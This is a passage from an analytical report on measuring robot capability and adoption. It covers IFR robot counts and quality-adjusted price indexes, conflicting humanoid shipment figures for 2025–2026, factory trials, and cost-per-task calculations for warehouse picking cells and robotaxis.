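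These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes every year, and IFR strongly discourages comparisons between reports. For example, IFR's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* gave consumer robot sales of close to 20 million for 2024, and the next report gave 34.2 million for 2025. Comparing the two suggests growth of about 71%, but IFR reports 37%, which implies sales of about 25 million in 2024. Much of the apparent growth therefore came from changes in the data.

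Sales of surgical robots rose by 57% to 8,400 in 2025. The IFR now counts medical robots separately from professional service robots and includes some machines that would not otherwise qualify as robots. The service-robot volume of *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025) explains that the surgical class covers devices with little or no autonomy, because the law may prohibit autonomy or the task may not need it.

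A surgeon typically steers a surgical robot throughout the operation. Hospitals may buy these robots for their precision, so rising sales don't show that they can operate with less human control. Their sales grew much faster than those of logistics robots, which rose by only 21%, even though many logistics robots have more autonomy and find their own way around a building.

### What economists learn from the counts

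Unit counts are more useful for studying where robots affect work. Two influential studies, Graetz and Michaels' *Robots at Work* (2018) and Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), rely on IFR data. According to the summary in *Measuring Robot Quality* (Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues, 2021), Graetz and Michaels found that robots raised productivity and wages without significantly changing the amount of work people did, while Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced both employment and wages.

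The results don't necessarily conflict, because the first study compared industries across countries and the second compared local labour markets in the US. The IFR doesn't publish counts for American towns, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries. If carmakers add 50 robots per 1,000 workers, a town where 20% of workers make cars has an exposure of 10 robots per 1,000 workers, while a town where 2% do has an exposure of 1.

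A unit count can be good enough for comparisons like these. If robots improve everywhere at the same time, the improvement affects both towns, so the difference in exposure is still informative. But the results apply to the robots in use at the time, and more adaptive machines could affect other jobs.

Gaps in the data also limit what economists can study. Jurkat and colleagues note that figures for the US included Canada and Mexico until 2011, and that only eight countries, all European, have industry figures for the whole period from 1993. Japan's figures before 2001 included single-purpose machines that IFR normally leaves out.

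Many economists also reject IFR's assumption that every robot keeps its full value for 12 years. They assume that the stock loses a fixed share of its value each year, often 10%. IFR's method was equivalent to an average loss of about 7% a year worldwide between 1993 and 2019.

The count is also commonly used to calculate robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 employees. In 2024 manufacturers in Western Europe had 267, compared with 204 in North America and 131 in Asia, according to IFR's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways*. Density allows fairer comparisons between large and small economies, but it also rises when factories cut jobs. If an industry with 200 robots and 10,000 employees loses 1,000 employees, its density rises from 200 to 222 with no new robots.

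### Adjusting for quality

Jurkat and colleagues criticise the stock for treating a robot from 1993 as equal to one from 2019. Prices offer a partial remedy. If P is an index of the average price of robots sold, and P* is an index of the price of a robot of constant quality, then quality per robot is

q = P / P*

If the average price of a robot falls from 100 to 80 while the price of a robot of constant quality falls from 100 to 50, the average robot is 1.6 times (80/50) as good as before. Multiplying the number of robots by this factor gives a quality-adjusted count.

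IFR published a quality-adjusted price index for 1990 to 2005. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2021) describe the method in a longer version of their review. Five manufacturers reported prices and specifications for two models each. IFR used computer prices to adjust for improvements in the control unit. For the mechanical parts, it tracked how much the robot could lift, how accurately it repeated a movement, how fast its joints moved and how far it could reach.

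Robot prices fell by 40% to 60% between 1990 and 2005, depending on the country. After adjustment for quality, they fell by more than 75%. Together, these figures imply that quality rose by at least 60%, or about 3% a year. IFR stopped producing the index because it took considerable effort and raised confidentiality problems.

Robot arms could score higher on the index without becoming more adaptive. A welding arm that became faster and more accurate would score higher even if it still repeated a fixed program. Adding a camera and software that let the same arm pick up unfamiliar parts would not improve any of the four mechanical measures.

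Fujiwara and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to 2018 using Japanese data. They calculated average prices from sales in each industry and application, then divided them by the Bank of Japan's quality-adjusted price index for industrial robots. Because there are several reasonable ways to average prices, they produced 12 measures of quality. All 12 rose during the 2000s, mostly by about 1% a year, but 10 of them fell during the 2010s.

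Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that average quality fell because cheaper, lower-quality models were spreading. When a factory buys a simple arm for a job that workers previously did by hand, it can lower the average even while the best robots improve.

The finding also complicates the case for adjusting the robot stock for quality. Jurkat and colleagues expect a quality-adjusted count to grow faster than the unit count if technology improves robots. On most of the Japanese measures, however, the adjusted count would have grown more slowly than the unit count during the 2010s.

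Neither result shows how capability changed, because both depend on how the price index adjusts for quality. Fujiwara and colleagues could not establish exactly how the Bank of Japan adjusts robot prices. For the wider category of general machinery, its most common method in 2008 used production costs. That method can miss an improvement that costs the manufacturer little, such as better software for an existing arm. Fujiwara and colleagues acknowledge leaving out software advances that make robots more efficient or extend their uses, so their index could fall even while robots become able to handle a wider range of objects.

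## Humanoid robot shipments and factory trials

A humanoid robot has a roughly human upper body with two arms, and moves on legs or, by some definitions, on wheels. Makers first shipped humanoids in large numbers in 2025, so humanoid counts don't have the long history or common definition that IFR's figures for industrial robots have. Published totals for the first half of 2026 range from about 19,100 to more than 40,000.

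### Five counts for the same six months

The lowest shipment total comes from the market research firm Smart Analytics Global, as reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Two other research firms, Counterpoint Research (2026) and IDC, reported higher totals. IDC's figures appear in IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). The two highest totals come from Chinese industry bodies. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports the count by the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports the count by a group called the Committee of 100.

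| Counted by | Coverage | First half of 2026 | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | World | about 19,100 | 272% |
| Counterpoint | World | over 22,000 | nearly 300% |
| IDC | World | nearly 25,000 | 432% |
| Application Alliance | Chinese makers | over 30,000 | – |
| Committee of 100 | China | over 40,000 | – |

The industry bodies left out foreign robots and still counted more than any of the research firms did for the whole world.

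The counts for 2025 disagreed too. The research firm Omdia put the total at roughly 13,000, according to *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026). Counterpoint Research put it at 16,000 in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, IDC (2026) at over 18,000, and the Alliance, as reported by CNMRA, at nearly 20,000.

The research firms agree better about growth. Their rates correspond to a doubling time of five or six months.

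Two Chinese companies, Agibot and Unitree, lead all three rankings by maker. Koetsier (2026) gives IDC's figures for both in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*.

| Counted by | Agibot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | 9,700 | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| IDC | 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 |

Counterpoint's total is higher than SAG's mainly because Counterpoint counts more robots from the two leading companies. IDC counts slightly fewer from those two than SAG does, but more than twice as many as SAG from all other companies.

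Small, cheap models probably account for part of the gap between IDC's count and the two lower ones. IDC noted that makers had begun selling such robots to consumers online. It also ranked Booster Robotics, which makes small humanoids, among the larger suppliers, according to the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. Booster is not in the top five in either of the other counts, although the fifth-largest supplier in Counterpoint's accounted for only 650 robots.

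The Committee's figure is harder to explain. Even with Counterpoint's high numbers for Agibot and Unitree, it would require all other Chinese makers to have shipped more than 23,000 robots, twice what IDC found for the rest of the world's makers combined. Counterpoint's total passed 38,000 only when the third quarter was included, according to *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (DIGITIMES, 2026). The Committee may have used a much wider definition or included orders, but *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) points out that it did not disclose its method.

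### Size, wheels and unsold robots

A strict definition excludes most humanoid robots from shipment counts. UBTech, a listed Chinese maker, counts only humanoids taller than 160 cm that are neither remote-controlled nor toys, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). It sold 1,079 such robots in 2025, an increase of 35,866%, which implies it sold three in 2024.

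UBTech ranked itself first in the world on that basis. Ngo reports that Omdia ranked it third, behind Unitree and Agibot, and estimated that Agibot shipped 5,168 humanoids. If both rankings are right, most of Agibot's robots fall outside UBTech's definition.

Shipment counts also depend on whether they include wheeled robots. The Shanghai government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026) describes a range that includes full-size, smaller and wheeled models, and Counterpoint's third-placed maker, Galbot, sells a two-armed machine on wheels for factories and warehouses. Wheels are often the sensible choice on a flat factory floor, so a count limited to legged robots could leave out some of the robots most likely to be doing useful work, while still including those used for dance performances.

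IDC classifies humanoids by size, by "mode of action" and by whether the customer is a consumer or a business. The full definitions are in a 16-page document that IDC sells for $7,500.

Counting robots at different stages of a sale makes less difference. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales, according to the listing prospectus cited by 廖. Customers had not formally accepted some of the shipped robots by the end of the year. The number built is 10% higher than the number booked as sales, a difference that could explain much of the gap between SAG and Counterpoint but not a total twice as high.

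Shipments to a maker's own affiliates could inflate a count further. Agibot, for example, promotes a rental service called Sharebot. If a maker ships robots to a rental company it partly owns, the robots may count as shipped before any outside customer has paid to use them. The published totals do not show how many such shipments they include.

### Who buys humanoids, and for what

Entertainment and commercial performances took the largest share of humanoids in 2025, followed by research and education and then data collection, according to the IDC figures that CGTN (2026) reports. Factories and warehouses came last. To collect data, people typically guide robots through tasks by remote control, and developers use the recordings to train the robots' software.

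Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026 allows a rough estimate of how many robots went to each use:

| Use | Share | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Shows, data production and research | over 60% | about 13,900 |
| Service and guidance, such as reception | 19% | about 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | about 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | about 1,100 |

At most 18% of the robots, or about 4,000, therefore went to factory and warehouse work. At the 2025 rate, factories install roughly 75 times as many industrial robots in six months. Probably well under 4,000 of the humanoids were doing productive work in factories and warehouses, because some were on trial. Including every service robot raises the maximum share to 37%, but Counterpoint notes that shops and unmanned pharmacies are also used to gather training data.

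SAG's breakdown is very different, with "industrial and commercial" uses above 70%, up from about 50% a year earlier. This may be because SAG counts paid performances as commercial. A robot that dances at a shopping centre earns money for its owner, but it can do so by repeating a programmed routine, which is fixed automation in the sense used here.

The share of shipments going to research and education, shows and government data-collection centres is falling, though. IDC put it at 83.8% in 2025 and 69% in the first half of 2026. Based on IDC's totals, that leaves about 2,900 robots for all other uses in 2025 and about 7,700 in the first six months of 2026. The annual rate for these other uses rose fivefold, while the rate for the three older uses slightly more than doubled. The other uses include tourism and household companions as well as car factories. In the third quarter, according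 to DIGITIMES, most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and public places.

Public money supports much of the demand. Fortune (2026) cites Morgan Stanley's finding that Chinese orders exceeded 2 billion yuan ($295 million) in 2025 and that many came from state-owned enterprises, which wanted the robots for power plants, data centres or entertainment. 第一财经 reports that, according to IDC, local governments and industrial parks also increased their support in 2026, partly through purchases. Chinese customers bought about 78% of the world's humanoids in IDC's count, so a change in Chinese policy could noticeably alter the global total.

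### What the factory trials reported

China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes a trial at Longcheer Technology, an electronics manufacturer in Nanchang, where eight Agibot robots worked around the clock on a tablet production line from 23 to 28 June. According to Agibot, they loaded, unloaded and moved tablets with an accuracy of 1 mm, and separated good products from bad with a 100% success rate. Yao Maoqing, a senior vice-president at the company, took this as proof that the robots were doing real production work.

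Eight robots running for six full days would log at most 1,152 robot-hours, a respectable length for a trial. But the account omits how many tablets the robots handled, how long each one took, how that compares with a human worker, and how often someone had to help. DYNA Robotics reported all four measures for its much more modest napkin-folding run.

Agibot did not report how often its eight robots needed human intervention, and that rate could completely change the assessment of their performance. If each stoppage takes a person two minutes to clear and each robot stops once an hour, the eight robots need 16 minutes of help an hour, or about a quarter of one person's time. If each stops every ten minutes, they need 96 minutes of help an hour, which would occupy more than one and a half workers full-time. Either rate is consistent with Agibot's report if "around the clock" allows for short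 stops.

The 100% success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many faulty tablets the robots handled. If they sorted 10,000 tablets and 1% were faulty, they had only 100 chances to let a bad one through. By the 3/n rule, catching all 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 3%. It is also unclear whether the robots judged the tablets themselves or acted on a result from the line's test equipment, which would be much easier.

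Agibot's most informative figure may be its robots' setup time. The first workstation took about four months to go live, and copies of it took one to two weeks. Copying a workstation shows that the company can repeat its own engineering. A more adaptable robot would shorten the four months, because it would need less preparation for a new job.

Other makers have described trials mainly by listing tasks. UBTech's Walker S robots have carried, sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines, according to 廖. Galbot announced a successful test on production lines at the battery maker CATL in March, which Counterpoint took as evidence that Galbot's robots adapt quickly to new surroundings. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August, the developer X-Humanoid told Tao and Zhang that its robots could read work orders and inspect electrical cabinets on their own, and were already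 in use in several provinces. These descriptions cover what the robots have attempted, but a buyer would also want to know how fast and reliably they did it.

One exhibitor at the conference, Robot++, did compare its robots with workers, but they are machines that cling to steel walls with magnets, not humanoids. A company engineer said that workers need 15 days to a month to inspect a large spherical tank, while the robots grind and inspect it in four days. That makes the robots roughly four to seven times as fast. Much of the gain probably comes from not having to put up scaffolding, so it reflects the robots' ability to climb more than any skill in inspection.

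The Committee of 100 cited its count of 40,000 shipments as evidence that humanoids had moved beyond small trials into routine deployment. A shipment count can't support that conclusion, because a robot counts as shipped whether it goes to an assembly line or a stage. Several exhibitors at the same conference told 廖's news service that they were still working with manufacturers on trials.

### Whether shipments lead capability

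Shipments could still be an early sign of capability. Sales pay for development, and larger production runs make robots cheaper, so more laboratories can afford to experiment with them. Robots at work also produce data that developers can use to improve the software. On this view, the benefits will appear later, so it matters little that today's humanoids mostly give performances or collect data. Tesla plans to use its first Optimus humanoids to gather training data, according to a headline in 第一财经's *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* (2026).

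The funding argument is weaker than the unit counts suggest. Unitree shipped 170% more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, by SAG's count, but expected its total revenue to rise by only 36% to 45%. The company also sells four-legged robots, so its humanoid revenue may have grown faster than the total. IDC found that revenue for the whole market rose by 323%, a large increase but still smaller than the growth in units.

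The value of the data depends on what the robots do. Developers may learn about balance from a robot on a stage, but it seldom has to insert a part or recover a dropped one. Data-collection centres are a more direct source of data on such tasks. Their robots can produce useful recordings even if people control every movement, so a large order from such a centre is an investment in future capability and does not show that the robots can already do the work.

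Shipments may instead have grown because of public support, curiosity and falling prices. The average price in IDC's figures fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, perhaps partly because small models made up more of the total. UBTech's full-size robots brought in about $109,000 each in 2025, including services, but each adds no more to a unit count than a small companion robot does. Fortune quotes the view that humanoids are still expensive to make, fragile and dependent on highly structured surroundings.

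Some of the best evidence for this reading comes from Agibot's supply chain chief, Zhan Kun, who told China Daily that the main obstacle to wider adoption was finding more uses that make commercial sense, not manufacturing capacity. The company had expanded its output from 5,000 robots to 15,000 in six months. If the robots could already do many factory jobs at a competitive cost, the main obstacle would more likely be making enough of them, even at that rate of growth.

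On the evidence so far, the second reading explains current sales better. That doesn't refute the first, which is about what those sales will lead to. Government data-collection centres fit both readings, since they are a form of public support that may also improve the robots. Counterpoint expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to take 72% of humanoid installations in 2027, four times the share that factories and warehouses took in early 2026. Checking that forecast against actual installations could help decide between the two readings.

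Regulation could also change shipment figures without any change in what robots can do. TechRepublic reports that new US rules generally keep new foreign-made models of advanced robots off the market. A fall in Chinese makers' US sales would therefore not be evidence that their robots had become less capable.

### Repeat orders, hours and unaided shifts

Repeat orders would be more informative than first orders. A factory may buy eight robots out of curiosity, for publicity or because a local government shares the cost. If it later orders 80 more for the same job with its own money, it has probably found that they are worth the price. Renewed rental contracts for factory work would provide similar evidence sooner, because a customer who rents can return a disappointing robot. Purchases or rentals by the robot maker's affiliates, or ones that depend on a subsidy, would be weak evidence.

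Hours worked would show whether customers use the robots after the trial ends. The amount of work a fleet does without help is

W = N × h × u

where N is the number of robots, h the hours each one works in a year, and u the share of those hours without human help. Suppose that one maker ships 10,000 robots that each work 100 hours a year, half of them with help. They do 500,000 hours of unaided work. Another maker ships 1,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours, 95% of them unaided. They do 3.8 million hours, nearly eight times as much from a tenth of the robots.

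The share of shifts that a robot completes without help would measure reliability more directly. Assuming that interventions occur at random, as in the time-horizon calculation for Tesla's software, a robot that needs help once every eight hours on average completes 37% of its eight-hour shifts alone. A robot that needs help once every 80 hours completes 90% of them alone.

A run as long as Agibot's can show that robots rarely need help. If nobody had to help any of the eight robots during 1,152 hours of work, the average time between interventions would be at least 384 hours, with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. The robots would then complete about 98% of their shifts unaided. Longcheer would still need to know how many tablets they moved per hour, because a robot that never stops can be too slow to be useful on the line.

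## Cost per task

Cost per task is the total cost of running a robot, human support included, divided by the number of tasks it completes successfully. For one hour of work,

c = (K + M + H) / G

where K is the cost of the machine, M the cost of maintenance and energy, H the cost of human support, and G the number of successful tasks.

A robot's weaknesses are harder to hide in cost per task than in most of the other measures. A robot can have a high success rate and still be slow, or need few remote operators and still drop things, but slowness and drops both raise its cost per task. A failed attempt uses machine time without adding to G. A slow robot spreads its hourly cost over fewer tasks. Operators' wages belong in H even if customers never hear about the operators. The drawback is that c also depends on prices, wages and hours of use.

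### An invented picking cell

Suppose a warehouse pays $250,000 for a picking cell, meaning an arm with its cameras, gripper and conveyors. It runs the cell for 6,000 hours a year over five years, so the purchase price works out to $8.33 an hour. Maintenance and energy add $3 an hour and remote help adds $2.50, for a total of $13.83 an hour.

The arm from the throughput example above makes 190 good picks an hour when it needs help once in 20 attempts, and 271 when it needs help once in 200.

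| Cell | Good picks per hour | Hourly cost | Cost per pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 190 | $13.83 | 7.3 cents |
| Fewer interventions | 271 | $13.83 | 5.1 cents |
| Fewer interventions, machine at half price | 271 | $9.67 | 3.6 cents |
| Original arm, machine at half price | 190 | $9.67 | 5.1 cents |

Reducing interventions cuts the cost by 30%, from 7.3 to 5.1 cents, and halving the machine's price then cuts it by another 30%. Only the first cut reflects a more capable arm. The last row shows that the unimproved arm also reaches 5.1 cents if its price halves, so a forecaster can't tell from the cost alone whether the arm has improved.

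The support contract also affects the cost per pick. If an operator costs $30 an hour, the contract's $2.50 an hour covers five minutes of help, or 30 seconds for each of the original arm's ten hourly interventions. The improved arm needs only about 43 seconds of help an hour. If the warehouse paid for just that time, a pick would cost 4.3 cents instead of 5.1.

These figures leave out interest and mistakes. Borrowing the $250,000 at 8% would raise the original cost from 7.3 to 8.4 cents. Mistakes could add more. Amazon's stowing robots damaged 0.24% of the items they tried to stow, and if each damaged item cost $10, the same rate here would add 2.4 cents to every attempt.

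### Break-even with a worker

People working alongside those robots stowed 243 items an hour. If a worker picks at that rate and costs the employer $30 an hour, each item costs 12.3 cents, which is more than with any version of the cell. But that assumes the cell runs 6,000 hours a year, or about three full shifts. On a single shift of 2,000 hours a year, the machine costs $25 an hour, and the original arm's picks cost 16.1 cents each.

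The cell breaks even when its hourly cost equals what the warehouse would pay people for the same number of picks. The table shows how many hours of use that takes, with the machine at full price and remote help still at $2.50.

| Worker's hourly cost | Original arm | Arm with fewer interventions |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 4,930 hours a year | 2,980 hours a year |
| $30 | 2,780 hours a year | 1,790 hours a year |
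| $40 | 1,940 hours a year | 1,280 hours a year |

A rise in labour costs from $20 to $30 improves the economics of the original arm slightly more than a tenfold reduction in interventions does at $20.

### What a robotaxi mile costs

Cost estimates for robotaxis differ so widely that they can't all measure the same thing. McKinsey's *Getting on board with shared autonomous mobility*, which cites a 2024 survey, puts the cost at $8.20 per vehicle mile in a typical US city with 1,000 cars in operation and projects about $1.30 by 2035.

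| Part of the cost | Estimate | Expected fall by 2035 | Implied cost in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and driving system | $1.64 | 85% | $0.25 |
| Local operations, such as mapping, charging and fleet management | $4.14 | 70% | $1.24 |
| Global deployment, such as launch teams and control centres | $2.40 | 85% | $0.36 |
| Total | about $8.20 | – | $1.85 |

The implied total is $1.85, not $1.30. Economies of scale in local operations, which McKinsey mentions separately from the 70%, may explain the difference.

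McKinsey expects better driving to account for only part of the fall in cost. With better driving, control-centre staff would intervene less often, and the cars would be busier because they could operate in wider areas. McKinsey also expects savings from cheaper sensors, longer-lasting vehicles, automated cleaning and moving some office work to other countries.

*Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, from the investment research firm Sacra, estimates costs of about $1.40 a mile for Waymo and $0.81 for Tesla. The Waymo figure is close to McKinsey's estimate for the vehicle alone, so Sacra may have left out most of the other costs. A nearly sixfold gap between two estimates for the same kind of service is much more likely to reflect which costs were counted than how well the cars drive.

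Alphabet's accounts give a very high upper limit on what a driverless mile costs Waymo. Hong's loss and revenue figures for the division that includes Waymo imply that the division spent about $2.42 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Waymo drove as far as it did in the second quarter, roughly 51 million miles, the division spent about $48 per driverless mile. That spending also covers other businesses, Waymo's research and its launches in new cities, none of which is needed to carry a passenger.

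A year earlier, the division lost $1.43 billion and had about 8% less revenue, according to the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒's *Waymo自動駕駛營收成長虧損擴大 Alphabet仍重金投資AI* (2026). The same calculation gives spending of about $57 a mile. Spending per mile therefore seems to have fallen by about a sixth while the loss grew by 43%. This could happen without any improvement in the cars, because a research budget doesn't grow with every mile driven.

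The cost of a trip should also include miles driven without a passenger. Waymo's share of empty miles in California recently rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. At Sacra's figure of $1.40 per mile driven, that rise would have increased the cost per mile with a rider from $2.38 to $2.69, or 13%, with the same cars.

Early forecasts underestimated such costs. *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (Axios, 2019) reports that General Motors put ride-hailing at around $3 a mile and expected about $1 without a driver. The researchers Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez disagreed. They estimated that a robotaxi in San Francisco would cost three times as much per mile as owning an older car, and attributed the gap to low utilisation. *Robotaxis* (Kunde, 2026) still puts the cost per kilometre far above that of a private car.

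### Fares are not costs

Fares are much easier to observe than costs. Obi, a company that compares ride prices, twice collected fares offered for trips in the San Francisco area. CleanTechnica (2025) reports the averages for March and April 2025, and This Life Mag's *Waymo Closes in on Uber and Lyft Prices* (2026) gives those for late 2025.

| Service | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
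| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | −$0.74 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | +$1.89 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | +$1.03 |
| Tesla | – | $8.17 | – |

Waymo's premium over Uber shrank from 31% to 13%, mostly because Uber's prices rose, so the drop overstates progress toward cheaper robotaxis. TaxiPoint attributes the narrowing to both lower Waymo fares and higher prices at Uber and Lyft. The gap between Waymo's and Uber's average prices narrowed by $2.63, and Uber's increase accounts for 72% of that.

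Even the 74-cent drop in Waymo's average price may not be a real price cut. The spring study covered San Francisco, and the later one added the South Bay, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). A different mix of trips could easily change the average by that much.

Tesla's low fares are even weaker evidence of low costs. Obi (2026) calculated an average of $1.99 per kilometre, or about $3.20 a mile, when every car still had a human safety driver. If that driver cost Tesla $25 an hour and the car gave two rides an hour, the driver alone would cost $12.50 a ride, well above the average fare. Axios notes that Tesla's cars may also be cheaper to operate because they have fewer sensors, as Elon Musk claims. Tesla could be both charging less than a ride costs and saving on operation, but fares alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributes.

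Sherwood News reports that Tesla first charged a flat fare of $4.20, then $6.90, before adopting prices that vary with demand. In the outlet's view, Tesla set its fares to attract customers, as Uber and Lyft once did. Tesla's passengers also waited longer, nearly 16 minutes on average compared with three to six for the other companies.

A fare can also be well above what a ride costs to provide. Some passengers pay extra for a car without a driver, and Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) reports that Zoox's rides could cost more than Uber's. According to Obi's release, Tesla charged less than half as much as its rivals. If that refers to the price per kilometre, Waymo's passengers paid more than $6.40 a mile. With 41% to 48% of miles empty, $6.40 comes to about $3.30 to $3.80 for each mile driven, including the empty ones. At that rate, Waymo would make a comfortable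 profit if its costs matched Sacra's figure and a heavy loss if they matched McKinsey's.

### Break-even in Guangzhou and Wuhan

Pony.ai has published figures that come closer to a cost per task. In its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), the company said that its newest robotaxis had reached break-even per vehicle in Guangzhou. Over two weeks in November 2025, each car earned an average of 299 yuan a day from 23 orders, after discounts and refunds, or 13 yuan (less than $2) per ride. If the break-even claim is right, the average ride cost no more than that to provide.

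The company said it included depreciation over six years, charging, remote assistance, ground staff, maintenance, insurance, parking and network costs. It didn't give an amount for each, so outsiders can't tell which fell. Higher fares could also have helped. Pony.ai's chief executive, James Peng, said on the call that a denser fleet shortens waiting times and lets the company charge more.

Cheaper hardware played a part. Pony.ai cut the cost of materials for its driving system by 70% from the previous generation, then by another 20% for vehicles built in 2026, for a total reduction of 76%. Kunde reports that Baidu's RT6 robotaxi costs less than $30,000 to make, and that Baidu says its service in Wuhan covers its costs per vehicle.

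The price of the car alone can determine whether a robotaxi makes money, even if the software is identical. Spread over six years, a $30,000 car costs about $14 a day, roughly a third of what each Pony.ai car earned per day in Guangzhou. A $125,000 car costs $57 a day, more than each car earned. FutureSearch cites a similar calculation, in which a robotaxi giving 30 trips a day pays for itself in a year at $125,000 and in three or four months at $32,000.

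Pony.ai's per-vehicle break-even figure also omits the cost of headquarters research, launches in new cities and expansion abroad, as Huxiu points out. The company reported an operating loss of $68.7 million on revenue of $44.6 million for the third quarter of 2026 (*内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026). Leaving out research makes sense when the company is deciding whether to add a car in Guangzhou, but not when judging whether the whole business covers its costs.

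The price of insurance may be the most useful number in those results. When Pony.ai renewed its policies, the premium per vehicle fell by 19%, from about 50% of the premium for a taxi with a human driver in 2025 to about 40%. A 19% cut would lower the ratio by about that much if premiums for ordinary taxis stayed the same, so a general fall in insurance prices probably doesn't explain it. Insurers may have concluded that the cars crash less often or less severely. They may also have charged extra in 2025 because they had little data, then dropped the surcharge once they had more.

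A company's accounts leave out some of the losses its robots cause. Kunde reports that in March 2026 many of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan stalled at the same time, some of them on elevated roads with passengers inside. The stalled cars delayed other drivers, and no figure for cost per ride includes the time those drivers lost.

### Amazon's 30 cents an item

The best-known savings figures for warehouse robots are internal projections from the leaked Amazon documents described above, not measured savings. Automation would save Amazon about 30 cents on each item and $12.6 billion in total from 2025 to 2027, according to heise online's *Amazon.com apparently hopes to replace 600.000 US employees with robots*, which summarises the New York Times report. Amazon replied that only some people in the company expect robots to replace so many potential jobs (Washington Times, 2025).

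The projected saving seems to be mostly wages. If the 160,000 avoided hires in the same documents built up evenly from zero over the three years, Amazon would avoid paying for 240,000 years of work. The $12.6 billion saving would then come to $52,500 per year of work, a plausible cost for a full-time warehouse employee. If Amazon raised wages, the saving per item would grow even if the robots stayed the same.

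Thirty cents is also far more than one robot arm could save on one pick. In the invented example, replacing a worker with the improved cell saves about 7 cents. Amazon's figure presumably adds up savings from all the stages an item passes through between arrival and delivery, including stowing, picking, packing and sorting. It may also include savings from drive units and better layouts, so it is weak evidence about any one machine.

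### Prices for rented robots

A customer can also rent a robot and pay by the hour or by the item picked. The rental price includes the supplier's profit, unless the supplier rents at a loss to gain customers or training data.

The type of contract determines whether the price per pick changes with the robot's capability. Suppose a supplier rents out the invented cell for $16 an hour, with maintenance and remote help included. The customer pays 8.4 cents per pick at 190 picks an hour and 5.9 cents at 271. If the contract instead sets a price of 8 cents per pick, the customer pays the same per pick at either rate, and the supplier's hourly profit rises from $1.37 to $7.85 with the faster rate.

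Per-pick prices can also indicate how reliable a supplier expects its robots to be, because the supplier bears the cost of every stoppage and failed attempt. A supplier that offers a low price on a long contract, without a subsidy, probably expects few of either. An hourly price leaves most of the risk of stoppages and failures with the customer.

### Recovering capability from cost

To separate capability from prices, an analyst can value each year's inputs at the prices of a single base year:

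c* = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

Each x is the amount of one input, such as machine hours or operator minutes, used per successful task, and each p is that input's price in the base year. The improved picking cell costs 5.1 cents per pick at its original prices, while the original cell still costs 7.3 cents per pick when bought at half price.

This requires companies to publish the parts. For the picking cell, two of them would be enough to tell the cases apart:

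| Cell | Machine hours per 1,000 good picks | Operator minutes per 1,000 good picks |
|---|---|---|
| Original, at either price | 5.3 | 26 |
| Fewer interventions | 3.7 | 2.6 |

Neither column depends on wages or the price of the machine. The tenfold improvement is also much clearer in the operator minutes than in the cost.

Fixing the price of a whole machine, however, can hide improvements in capability. McKinsey expects future driving systems to need fewer sensors and less computing power while performing at least as well. If better software lets a company remove half the sensors, the car's lower price reflects that improvement. An analyst can avoid hiding it by fixing the prices of components, such as a camera or a processor, and letting the number of components change. IFR's abandoned price index similarly missed software improvements.

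Neither fixed prices nor success rates correct for easier work, so the parts list also needs to include which tasks the robot received and what share of the total they made up.

### When cost is the better measure

Unadjusted cost is more useful for predicting adoption than a pure measure of capability. A warehouse manager comparing a robot arm with a night shift cares about what each costs, regardless of whether a cheaper motor or better software lowered the arm's cost. L.E.K. Consulting's *US Warehouse Automation’s Next Act*, based on a 2026 survey of 200 such decision-makers, found that cutting operating costs was a leading reason to invest, along with higher throughput and better accuracy.

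More than 80% of the warehouse operators surveyed by L.E.K., which advises companies in this market, said their automation paid for itself in under two years. That is hard to reconcile with the returns of 20% to 40% that L.E.K. also reports, which would mean a payback of two and a half to five years if they were annual. Buyers who regret an investment may also be less likely to describe it accurately.

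Two improvements that lower cost per task equally can have different payback times. Compared with a worker at $30 an hour, the original picking cell pays for itself in 2.3 years. Reducing interventions and halving the machine's price each bring the cost to 5.1 cents per pick, but payback takes 1.5 years with fewer interventions and 1.2 years with the cheaper machine. A company short of capital would prefer the cheaper machine.

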